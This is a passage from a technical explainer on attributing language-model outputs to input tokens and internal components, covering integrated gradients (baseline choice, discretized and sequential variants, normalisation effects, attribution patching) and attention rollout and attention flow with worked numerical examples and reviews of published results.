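$$s_i = (e_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_i}F\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - b)\right)$$

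The dot product sums over the entries of the embedding (768 in the smallest GPT-2) to give one score per token. Completeness still holds after this sum, so the thirteen scores for the prompt about Alice and Bob add up to the logit of "Alice" minus its logit at the baseline. The sum loses some information, because large positive and negative terms can cancel and leave a token with a score near zero.

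*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied the method to two text systems, neither of them a transformer. One was a classifier that predicted whether the answer to a question about a table would be a number, a date, a name or yes/no. The scores showed that it treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, which hand-written rules already did, and "total number" as another, which suggested a new rule. They also revealed a flaw: in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the classifier treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The other system was the translator that needed up to 1,000 steps, an LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time). In its German version of "good morning ladies and gentlemen", most of the credit for "und" went to "and", and most of the credit for "Morgen" to "morning". The only evidence for the translation scores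 was that they made intuitive sense, which tests only their plausibility.

### Choosing a baseline for text

Both applications used all-zero embeddings as the baseline, except that the translator's start and end markers kept their own embeddings. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. It acknowledges that the zero vector, unlike a black image, is not a valid input. The argument suits a single-task classifier better than a language model, because a word that is irrelevant to one of a language model's predictions may determine the next.

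Later work tried other baselines. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists zero, average, unknown-word and mask embeddings as possible choices. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes zero, mask, padding and mean baselines for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

| Baseline | What the vector stands for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
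| Zero | Nothing in the vocabulary | The model never met it in training |
| Padding | Filler that brings short texts to a common length | Its embedding may be untrained |
| Unknown | A word outside the vocabulary | Tokenizers that can spell any text in bytes don't need one |
| Mask | A hidden word that the model must guess | Causal decoders normally train without it |
| Mean | The average of all token embeddings | It is not a token either |

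The choice of baseline can change how the tokens rank. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the model is $F = 3e_1 + e_2$, with $e_1 = 1$ and $e_2 = 2$. Against a baseline of 0 for both tokens, the scores are 3 and 2. Against a baseline of 1, they are 0 and 1. The token that ranked highest now scores 0 because it equals its baseline, just as the black pixels of a blackbird score 0 against a black baseline.

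Users sometimes leave a token unchanged in the baseline so that it scores zero, as the RoBERTa work does with the markers for the start and end of the text. This choice matters more in a causal decoder, because the first token is often an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Keeping the first token in the baseline guarantees it a score of zero, and replacing it may give it much of the attribution, but neither result is a finding about the text.

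For models trained with a mask token, that token has the strongest support as a baseline. Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that an untrained padding vector could lie close to some meaningful word, whereas training teaches the model to treat the mask as a stand-in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) checked which of the two brings the model's output closer to zero. They hardly differed for a single token, but at ten tokens the output was 0.48 with masks and 0.97 with padding. For texts of 25 to 100 tokens, the output stayed below 0.1 with masks and was at least 0.69 with padding.

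This criterion doesn't carry over well to next-token prediction because a logit of zero has no special meaning: adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A difference of zero between the logits for "Alice" and "Bob" is meaningful, since it makes the two tokens equally likely.

Causal decoders have no obvious baseline for integrated gradients. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline because its model was trained with many tokens replaced by masks. It points out that autoregressive models have no such baseline because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Zero baselines are still common. *Noiser* (2025), for example, uses one for integrated gradients in its comparison of attribution methods on large language models. Doubts about zero baselines go back at least to *How do Decisions Emerge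 across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), where integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern and the zero baseline was the suspected cause.

The baseline can also be made of real words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a widely used attribution library, recommends reference values that fit the context and keep the text natural, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" and "doctor" for "lawyer". The advice concerns methods that replace words outright, but integrated gradients can use such a baseline too. The scores then explain the difference in output between the two texts. If the texts differ in only one token, the integral is unnecessary, because that token receives the whole difference, which two forward passes give directly.

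### Inputs that lie between words

Even with a sensible baseline, integrated gradients uses the model's gradients at unnatural inputs between the baseline and the actual text. The vector halfway between the embeddings of the mask token and "Alice" corresponds to no token, and the model's behaviour there is a side effect of training. All the other tokens are halfway to their baselines at the same time, so the context is equally unnatural.

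How much this matters depends on where along the path the output changes. Suppose the output follows a steep S-curve,

$$F(\alpha) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(20(\alpha - 0.5)\big), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

At $\alpha = 0.35$ the output is sigmoid(−3) ≈ 0.047, and at $\alpha = 0.65$ it is sigmoid(3) ≈ 0.953. About 91 per cent of the change therefore occurs in the middle 30 per cent of the path, while the last tenth, closest to the real text, accounts for 0.03 per cent. Completeness fixes the total of the scores, but the gradients in the middle stretch, at inputs the model never receives in use, determine how that total is divided among the tokens and therefore how the tokens rank.

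Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, responded by replacing the straight line with a chain of points near real words. The chain starts at the word and works back to the baseline:

1. Look up the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary, and choose one as an anchor.
2. Keep each entry of the anchor that lies between the word's value and the baseline's. Move any other entry to a point $1/m$ of the way from the word to the baseline.
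3. Take the corrected vector as the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor until there are $m$ points.
4. Multiply the gradient at each point by the step to the next point, and add up the products.

With $m = 30$, a word entry of 1 and a baseline of 0, an anchor entry of 0.6 stays as it is, while one of 1.3 becomes 0.97. The correction keeps each entry moving in one direction, which the approximation of the integral requires. A "greedy" version chooses the anchor that needs the smallest correction, and another version chooses the anchor with the most entries already in range.

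Sanyal and Ren tested both on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), each trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews from three datasets. On DistilBERT with the SST2 dataset, the greedy version reduced the average distance from a path point to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. They report improvements over ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, where the paths also came much closer to real words but comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198.

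That exception and a control experiment both cast some doubt on the explanation for the gains. In the control, Sanyal and Ren replaced their search with anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. On DistilBERT, the random anchors achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement in log-odds (the fall in log-probability after removing the top-scored words) on IMDB, and about 65 per cent on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. So the choice of neighbours contributed less than one would expect from the method's design. Across all nine combinations, the correlation between closeness to words and the log-odds score averaged only 0.32.

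More steps bring the sum closer to the integral on a straight line, but on the discretized path they add anchors and lengthen the path, and the error grows. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds of this cut the error from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent but did not improve the explanation as measured by their log-odds score, which got slightly worse, moving from −1.259 to −1.181 (lower is better).

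*Sequential Integrated Gradients* leaves the line straight but moves one word at a time, from the mask to the word, while the rest of the sentence stays intact. The model then sees at most one vector that isn't a token. Summing over the embedding's entries and applying completeness to this single move gives

$$s_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with token } i \text{ masked})$$

so a token's total is just the effect of masking it. The integral adds only a breakdown by embedding entry, which users rarely look at. Thirteen tokens with 50 steps each need 650 forward and backward passes, whereas fourteen forward passes would give the same totals without numerical error.

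The method therefore has the same weakness as removing tokens one by one. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, it gives each input zero, while ordinary integrated gradients gives each a half. It also has an advantage in Enguehard's test, which masks the top or bottom 20 per cent of words and measures how the prediction changes, because its score for each word equals the effect of masking that word alone.

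### What normalisation does to the path

These repairs came from work on BERT-like models. Many newer decoders use RMSNorm and encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a position vector to the embedding. Both differences affect the integration path. The consequences for a zero baseline described below are derived from the formulas, not taken from published measurements.

Let $r$ be the root mean square of the entries of $e_i$, $g$ the learned rescaling, and $\varepsilon$ the small constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. At a point $\alpha$ on the path, the first attention layer reads

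$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha e_i) = g \odot \frac{\alpha e_i}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 r^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As long as $\alpha r$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the two factors of $\alpha$ cancel. The layer receives practically the same input at $\alpha = 0.5$ as at $\alpha = 1$, and writes the same vector $a_i$. Only below a threshold of about $\alpha^* = \sqrt{\varepsilon}/r$ does its input fade.

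After this layer the stream at position $i$ holds $\alpha e_i + a_i$. Moving towards the baseline shrinks the embedding's share of the stream, but $a_i$ still carries information from the other tokens at full strength. The first layer can still extract information from the text until just before the baseline, where that information suddenly disappears, whereas a photograph fades evenly to black.

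Above the threshold, a small step along the path does not change the first attention layer's input, so a token gets no credit for its effect through first-layer attention. If a first-layer head copies information about "Alice" to a later position, all the credit for that copying comes from the short stretch of the path where the embeddings are nearly zero.

Evenly spaced steps can miss that stretch. For example, an output that follows the size of the normalised input, $F(\alpha) = \alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \alpha^{*2}}$, climbs from 0 to almost 1. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 1$, the threshold $\alpha^*$ is 0.001. Twenty steps recover only 0.0005 of the total, 1,000 steps recover 0.51, and 10,000 steps recover 0.95. If the embeddings are a hundred times shorter, the threshold is 0.1 and twenty steps already recover 0.75. The size of the error therefore depends on the model, and comparing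 the sum of the scores with the change in output will show how large it is.

Placing more steps near zero would help. A non-zero baseline also helps, because the mixture of baseline and word embedding changes direction along the path, and normalisation preserves direction. But if the baseline is much shorter than the word embedding, most of the change in direction still happens early. With a mean embedding a tenth as long as the word's, the two contribute equally at $\alpha \approx 0.09$. The derivation doesn't apply to GPT-2, which adds a position vector, so $\alpha e_i + p_i$ changes direction along the whole path.

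The closest published evidence is indirect. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients, computed with 20 points, with the gradient at the actual input multiplied by the input, using Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. Their deletion test replaces the top-scored tokens with zeros and tracks the log-probability of the correct word, so a more negative result is better. On passages whose last word depends on distant clues, integrated gradients scored −0.69 on the smallest Gemma 3 model, against −1.56 for the single gradient. On the larger Llama 3.2 model the scores were −0.69 and −1.12 respectively, while on the Qwen2.5 models the two methods were nearly level. Poorly placed steps could explain the weaker results, but so could other causes, such as attention sinks. An experiment to separate these two causes would need to vary the spacing of the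 steps and the treatment of the first token independently.

### Steps, cost and the one-step case

With a single step and a zero baseline, the sum has one term, the gradient at the actual input, and the score becomes

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i}F(e)$$

This is "input times gradient", which people often present as a separate method. It never evaluates the model on an unnatural input, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass. However, it does not satisfy completeness, because its scores add up to the slope of the output at the end of the path instead of the total change in output. For the S-curve above, that slope is 0.0009, although the output rose by almost 1.

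Using more steps should therefore explain saturated outputs more accurately. But in the deletion tests of Liu and colleagues, twenty steps clearly outperformed a single step in only one of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The extra steps sample regions where the gradients may be uninformative, which can outweigh the benefit of averaging.

Step counts in published work vary widely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* ran integrated gradients with 100 and with 1,000 steps. It combined each step count with two baselines and applied the method to both probabilities and logits, which made eight versions. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 10 on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They describe the method as noisy on deep models and say that computing it accurately takes a lot of computation.

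Computing time also grows with the length of the output, because every generated token needs its own set of scores. For one example on a single graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. At that rate, twenty steps would take about 1.9 seconds, and explaining every token of a 200-token answer would take more than six minutes, unless the runs were batched together.

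Frozen attention avoids part of the path problem by keeping the attention weights from the real forward pass while the embeddings move, so no head uses weights computed from interpolated embeddings. However, the scores add up to the change in the frozen model's output, which can differ from the original model's output at the baseline. The scores also omit any influence a token has on the attention weights. For example, if the second "Bob" matters because it makes a later head attend less to the first, the scores omit that effect. Arora and colleagues also freeze the normalisation divisors and part of the feed-forward nonlinearity. With one more rule for products, a single backward pass then gives complete scores.

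### Integrated gradients inside the model

The same formula can give credit to attention heads or neurons instead of tokens, and these internal quantities sometimes have a natural baseline. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) explains a single attention weight in terms of the vectors that together make up the scores before the softmax. Its path runs from scores of zero to the actual scores in 64 steps. Scores of zero represent "no preference" because they give every position equal weight, and the points in between give softer versions of the real attention pattern. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weight on the top position rises from 0.33 to 0.67 along the path, and this rise is divided among the vectors. A vector that raises every position's score equally gets no credit, because it leaves the softmax output unchanged.

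To apply integrated gradients to a component in the middle of the network, researchers have to choose which quantity to interpolate. Arora and colleagues distinguish three versions. Let $y$ be the component's activation, with value $y(x)$ on the input and $y(x')$ on the baseline.

- Conductance moves the input from $x'$ to $x$, lets $y$ follow, and at each step multiplies the gradient $\partial F/\partial y$ by the change in $y$ during that step.
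- "IG-inputs" moves the input in the same way but averages the gradients first, and then multiplies the average by the total change $y(x) - y(x')$.
- "IG-activations" leaves the input at $x$ and moves $y$ itself from $y(x')$ to $y(x)$.

A small example shows how much they can differ. Let the input $t$ go from 0 to 1, with components $y = t^2$ and $z = t$ and output $F = yz$.

| Version | Score of $y$ | Score of $z$ | Sum |
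|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The output rises by 1, and only conductance gives attributions that sum to 1. IG-inputs is wrong because it takes a plain average of the gradients, which ignores that $y$ grows slowly at first and quickly later. IG-activations measures the effect of resetting each component alone, rather than its contribution as conductance does, and resetting either component eliminates the whole product. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled of the three, but recent benchmarks use the other two.

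The removal question has a cheaper approximation. Activation patching runs a model on a corrupted prompt, inserts one activation from the clean prompt, and records how the output changes. For the Alice and Bob prompt, the corrupted version could have "Alice" in place of the second "Bob". Each activation needs its own forward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these runs with a linear estimate,

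$$\big(y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all activations together. For every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times. The estimate works fairly well for small activations such as the output of one head, and badly for the whole residual stream. Replacing the stream is a large change, and the gradient at the starting point says little about the far end. Nanda therefore recommends using it to find candidates and checking them by actual patching.

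Attribution patching is a one-step version of integrated gradients that takes the gradient at the baseline, while input times gradient takes it at the input. If $F = yz$ and both components are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, attribution patching gives each component a score of 0 and input times gradient gives each a score of 1. Each method correctly predicts the effect of a different intervention. Inserting the clean $y$ into the corrupted run leaves the product at 0, while inserting the corrupted $y$ into the clean run lowers it from 1 to 0.

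The path can also run between two real prompts instead of starting from zeros. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, score heads and feed-forward layers this way. With one step, the score is again the gradient at the actual input, but multiplied by the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts. They also train a ranking of the components directly. A mask blends each component's activation with its value on the other prompt, and training adjusts the mask so that the model keeps its answer when only the top-ranked components keep their own activations. They prove that the first training step gives the integrated-gradients scores on average, with the points on the path weighted by how often training samples them. After full training, the ranking did significantly better than integrated gradients on a benchmark for locating the components behind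 an answer.

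## Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention weights require no baseline, and a heatmap of them looks like an explanation because it often resembles the way a person reads. Many papers before 2019 presented such heatmaps as the reasons for a model's decisions. Two groups then tested whether the highlighted words had determined the output.

### The dispute over raw attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly tested models older than the transformer. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ at each position. A single attention layer gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. If the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

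Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball to 0.47 on hospital notes about diabetes. Correlations between attention weights and the effect of removing single words were similar, from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and word removal generally agreed much better with each other than either did with attention. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM.

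For the second test, they kept the vectors $h_t$ and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of 0.006. For notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, however, moving the weights away from a few words changed the prediction, probably because those words determine the classification.

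Alternative attention weights are easy to find because the LSTM can spread the same information across many positions. In a two-class model, the weights affect the output only through the sum $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $s_t$ is the score that position $t$ would give alone. Suppose three positions all carry the information that the text is negative, and their scores are −4.0, −4.1 and −4.2. Any choice of weights then gives a sum between −4.2 and −4.0, so the probability of the positive class stays between 0.015 and 0.018.

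In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention, checking only whether the weights identify the important vectors $h_t$, not which words those vectors came from. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final classification step on topic and review-rating tasks with five or ten classes. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in their main recurrent models, the decision stayed the same after either removal for 84 to 90 per cent of the texts.

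They then removed vectors in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. Ranking by attention required more removals than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models whose encoder mixed information between positions, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. One reason to expect this is that the gradient, unlike the weight alone, reflects the vector that the weight multiplies.

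The results also depended on how much context the encoder drew on. With an encoder that used only two neighbours on each side, decisions flipped after far fewer removals than with a recurrent one. With no encoder, ranking the vectors by attention generally worked as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. Attention was therefore most informative when each vector still represented a single word.

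Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the experiments with altered weights. Training fits the attention layer and the rest of the model to each other, so weights that someone constructs separately for each text may not be weights that any trained model would produce. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which leaves 179 weights to produce one number. They proposed four tests of their own:

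- **Equal weights.** They trained models whose attention weights were all equal. On two news datasets the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) hardly fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so attention had little to explain there. The second of these is the hockey and baseball set on which Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations. On the diabetes notes F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
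- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For notes classified as showing no diabetes, the weights already varied a lot between these models, which makes it less surprising that a search can find different ones.
- **Borrowed weights.** They trained a simple network that scores each word without its context and combines the scores using fixed weights. On the diabetes notes it reached an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights.
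- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. On film reviews its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69, with no loss of accuracy. But when an adversary with more divergent weights supplied them to the simple network, F1 was 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights.

So attention weights contain information about which words matter, but a model can reach the same predictions with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that this is a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation of a decision, but that it doesn't rule out plausible ones. Later work has mostly been cautious. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports experiments on whether attention helps people understand a model, and concludes that it cannot serve as an explanation. *Interpreting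 Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that ablation must confirm. Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when gradient-based and similar measures already exist. *Order in the Court* (2021) repeats the question in its survey of explanation methods.

### When a position no longer stands for its token

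The 2019 experiments concerned a single attention layer on top of an encoder. A transformer stacks many attention layers, and in the higher ones, attention to position 9 of the example prompt draws on information from other tokens as well as "Bob".

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) wanted to convert attention to positions into attention to input tokens. They trained a small transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model must use "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model had no causal mask and predicted the verb's number from the final vector of an extra token called CLS. It was right 96 per cent of the time.

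The attention patterns differed between positions in the first few layers and were almost uniform above the third. If all positions have come to hold similar information, it makes little difference which of them a head attends to, so uniform attention need not mean that the model used every token equally.

### Attention rollout

Rollout follows the weights back through the layers to the input:

1. Run the model once and keep the attention weights of every head in every layer.
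2. In each layer $l$, average the weights over the heads. This gives a matrix $W^{(l)}$ whose row $i$ shows how position $i$ distributes its attention.
3. Mix in the residual connection by forming $A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.
4. Multiply the matrices from the top layer $L$ down to the first, $R = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$.
5. Read the scores from the row of $R$ that belongs to the position where the model makes its prediction.

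The halves in step 3 come from a simplified picture of a layer. If $V$ holds the vectors at all positions, attention adds $WV$ to $V$, so the new vectors are $V + WV = (W + I)V$. Each row of $W + I$ sums to 2, so dividing by 2 turns the entries back into proportions.

Consider two tokens and two layers, again without a causal mask. In layer 1, position 1 has attention weights (0.8, 0.2) and position 2 has (0.6, 0.4). In layer 2 the rows are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). Mixing in the identity and multiplying gives

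$$R = A^{(2)}A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.33 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

Position 2 gives position 1 a raw weight of only 0.1 in the top layer, but rollout gives token 1 a score of 0.33 and token 2 a score of 0.67. Rollout's matrix multiplication adds up the products of the weights along every route to a token. For token 1, the route through position 1 between the two layers contributes 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The route through position 2 contributes much more, 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, because position 2 already gave token 1 a weight of 0.3 in the first layer.

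Every row of $A^{(l)}$ sums to 1, so the rollout scores also sum to 1. This resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, but the total is 1 for every text and prediction, regardless of the logit.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, uses the same matrices $A^{(l)}$ but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the most that can flow to it from the output position if no pipe carries more than its capacity and every position in between passes on exactly what it receives. Standard maximum-flow algorithms compute this score.

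In the two-token example, the route from the top of position 2 to token 1 through position 1 has capacities 0.05 and 0.9, so it can carry 0.05. The route through position 2 has capacities 0.95 and 0.3, so it can carry 0.3. Token 1 therefore scores 0.35. For token 2, the two routes can carry 0.05 and 0.7, so it scores 0.75. The scores add up to 1.10 because each is calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available. In deeper networks, routes share connections, so a maximum-flow algorithm is needed instead of simply adding up what each route can carry.

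Rollout multiplies the weights along a route, while flow takes the smallest one. For a single chain of six connections with weight 0.5 each, rollout gives 0.016 and flow gives 0.5. A token's flow score is never lower than its rollout score. Rollout sends a fraction of at most 1 through each position and divides it according to the capacities, so it never exceeds them. The amount it delivers to a token is therefore a possible flow, and the flow score is the largest possible flow. Abnar and Zuidema observed that in practice flow spreads its scores over a set of tokens, while rollout is more sharply focused.

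Flow also takes far more computation. For a model with $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, they estimate that the number of operations is of order $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about $3 \times 10^7$ operations for rollout and $10^{15}$ for flow, before constant factors. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation for flow by 16. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) suggest shrinking the graph by skipping or merging layers and by grouping tokens, which makes the result less precise.

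### What the calculation assumes

Both methods need only the attention weights, so they are easy to apply to any transformer, but they rely on strong assumptions about the rest of the model.

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| A weight is the proportion of information that passes between two positions | Information can be copied without being used up, and a head may take only one feature of a token, such as whether it is plural |
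| The residual connection always supplies half | The real sizes of the stream and of the vector that attention adds to it |
| All heads count equally | Some heads may write long vectors and others almost nothing |
| Value vectors, output matrices and feed-forward layers do not matter | What a head reads from a position, and what later processing does with it |
| Nothing counts against a prediction | Tokens that make the predicted token less likely |
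| The predicted token plays no part | Differences between the reasons for one continuation and for another |

Fixing the residual share at 0.5 can determine which token ranks first. If the share in the example is $r$ instead, the rollout score of token 1 is $(1-r)(0.62 + 0.08r)$. This is 0.62 with no residual connection ($r = 0$), 0.33 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.07 at $r = 0.9$. The ranking of the two tokens reverses at about $r = 0.22$.

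Averaging the heads gives the same importance to every chain that picks one head from each layer, because a product of averages equals the average of all the products. The verb-number model has $8^6 = 262{,}144$ such chains. In a trained model, a head may use little of the earlier heads' output, in which case many of these chains carry no information. To examine one head, Abnar and Zuidema suggest using its own weights in its layer and the average in all layers below, but this still treats every chain through the lower layers as equally important.

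The value vectors matter even within one layer. Suppose a head gives two positions attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5 after multiplication by the output matrix. The head then adds a vector of length 0.09 from the first position and one of length 0.5 from the second. Rollout would still give the first position a score nine times higher.

The last two assumptions are a particular problem for a language model. Rollout cannot show that the second "Bob" in the example prompt counts against one name and for the other. Like raw attention weights, its scores are the same whichever name is being explained, so the contrast between "Alice" and "Bob" is zero for every token.

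### The original evidence

Abnar and Zuidema compared each method's scores for the CLS token with two other measures on 2,000 test sentences. One was how much the probability of the correct class changed when they replaced a token with an unknown-word token, and the other was the input gradient. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
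|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Ablation | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Ablation | Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

At the top layer, both methods agreed with ablation much better than raw attention did. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still represents its own token, reached 0.69 against ablation and 0.53 against gradients. Rollout through all six layers reached only 0.71 and 0.54, so on this task the CLS token's first-layer weights alone were almost as informative. Flow had a clearer advantage over first-layer attention when gradients were the benchmark. Results also varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for rollout's 0.71.

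In the first column, raw attention scores 0.69 against ablation while rollout and flow score 0.32, which is odd because the methods differ in the first layer only in the added identity matrix. Adding it halves every attention score in the CLS row and gives an extra half to CLS itself, so the order of the other tokens stays the same. The drop must therefore come from CLS moving up the ranking. This is possible with short texts, since moving one of ten tokens from last place to first leaves a correlation of only 0.45 with the original ranking. Much of what the table measures may thus depend on how a method ranks the CLS token, which gives no information about the words.

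The second experiment used DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Over 100 samples, the correlation with gradients at the top layer averaged 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All three averages are close to zero. The standard deviation across samples was about 0.2, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02, and the advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention is small and uncertain. DistilBERT is larger than the verb-number model and had been pretrained on general text, and sentiment can depend on many words at once. The experiment does not show which of these differences caused the weaker result.

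The remaining evidence consists of single examples. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", both methods gave more attention at the top layer to the word BERT preferred as the missing pronoun's referent. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow did. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the methods rely on simplifying assumptions, and they warn that both will favour early tokens in decoders with a causal mask.

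A flow score is hard to interpret without a second measurement, as a later application illustrates. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, studied why translation systems sometimes drop a "not". They computed attention flow from the decoder back to the source words and found no shortage of flow that could help detect or repair the errors. They concluded that the system was not simply failing to pass on the negation, and looked for causes in the training data instead. Their conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the first assumption in the table. A decoder can attend strongly to "not" even when the vector it reads there no longer contains the negation, and attention flow would not show the loss.

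### What agreement with gradients can show

Gradients depend on the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the predicted class, and rollout does not. A high correlation between rollout and gradient scores, as in the verb-number results, therefore suggests that leaving these out did not change the ranking of the tokens much on that model and task.

Agreement with gradients cannot show that the scores are correct, because gradients measure sensitivity, whereas rollout is supposed to measure contribution. In the earlier investment example, the rankings by sensitivity and contribution were opposite, so a perfect measure of contribution would have a correlation of −1 with the gradients. Jain and Wallace also warn against treating gradients as ground truth, and admit that how strong a correlation should be is partly subjective.

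Rank correlation also counts every pair of tokens equally, including pairs in which neither token matters. Jain and Wallace considered whether noise from such pairs could explain their low correlations, but argued that it should then have lowered the agreement between gradients and word removal as well. Their comparison also used the absolute size of each gradient, so it counted a word as important even if it lowered the prediction's score, and did not penalise attention for failing to distinguish such words from those that raised the score.

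Comparing the scores with ablation is closer to what many users want to know. But when two words are redundant, ablating either one alone barely changes the output, so a method that credits both will look wrong.

### Attention flow as a Shapley value

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to prefer flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked whether attention scores can be the Shapley values of some cooperative game. A player's Shapley value is the average change in payoff when that player joins, over all orders of joining. Raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values if one token receives more attention than another. Shapley values add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. But each position that attends to others adds weights summing to 1, whichever group it joins, so its Shapley value would be 1 however much attention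 it received. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extend this argument to rollout. The effect of removing a single token is also not a Shapley value, except in trivial cases.

They argue that attention flow gives Shapley values under two conditions. All the players must be in the same layer, for example the input tokens, and a group's payoff must be the total flow when only its members can carry flow. In their proof, they reason that tokens in one layer have no connections to each other, so blocking one leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Each token would then add the same amount to every group it joins, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

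Metzger and colleagues dispute this step because tokens in the same layer can share limited capacity elsewhere in the network. Suppose a position attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, but receives a weight of only 0.5 from the layer above. Either token alone can carry a flow of 0.5, but both together also carry only 0.5, so the second token adds nothing once the first is included.

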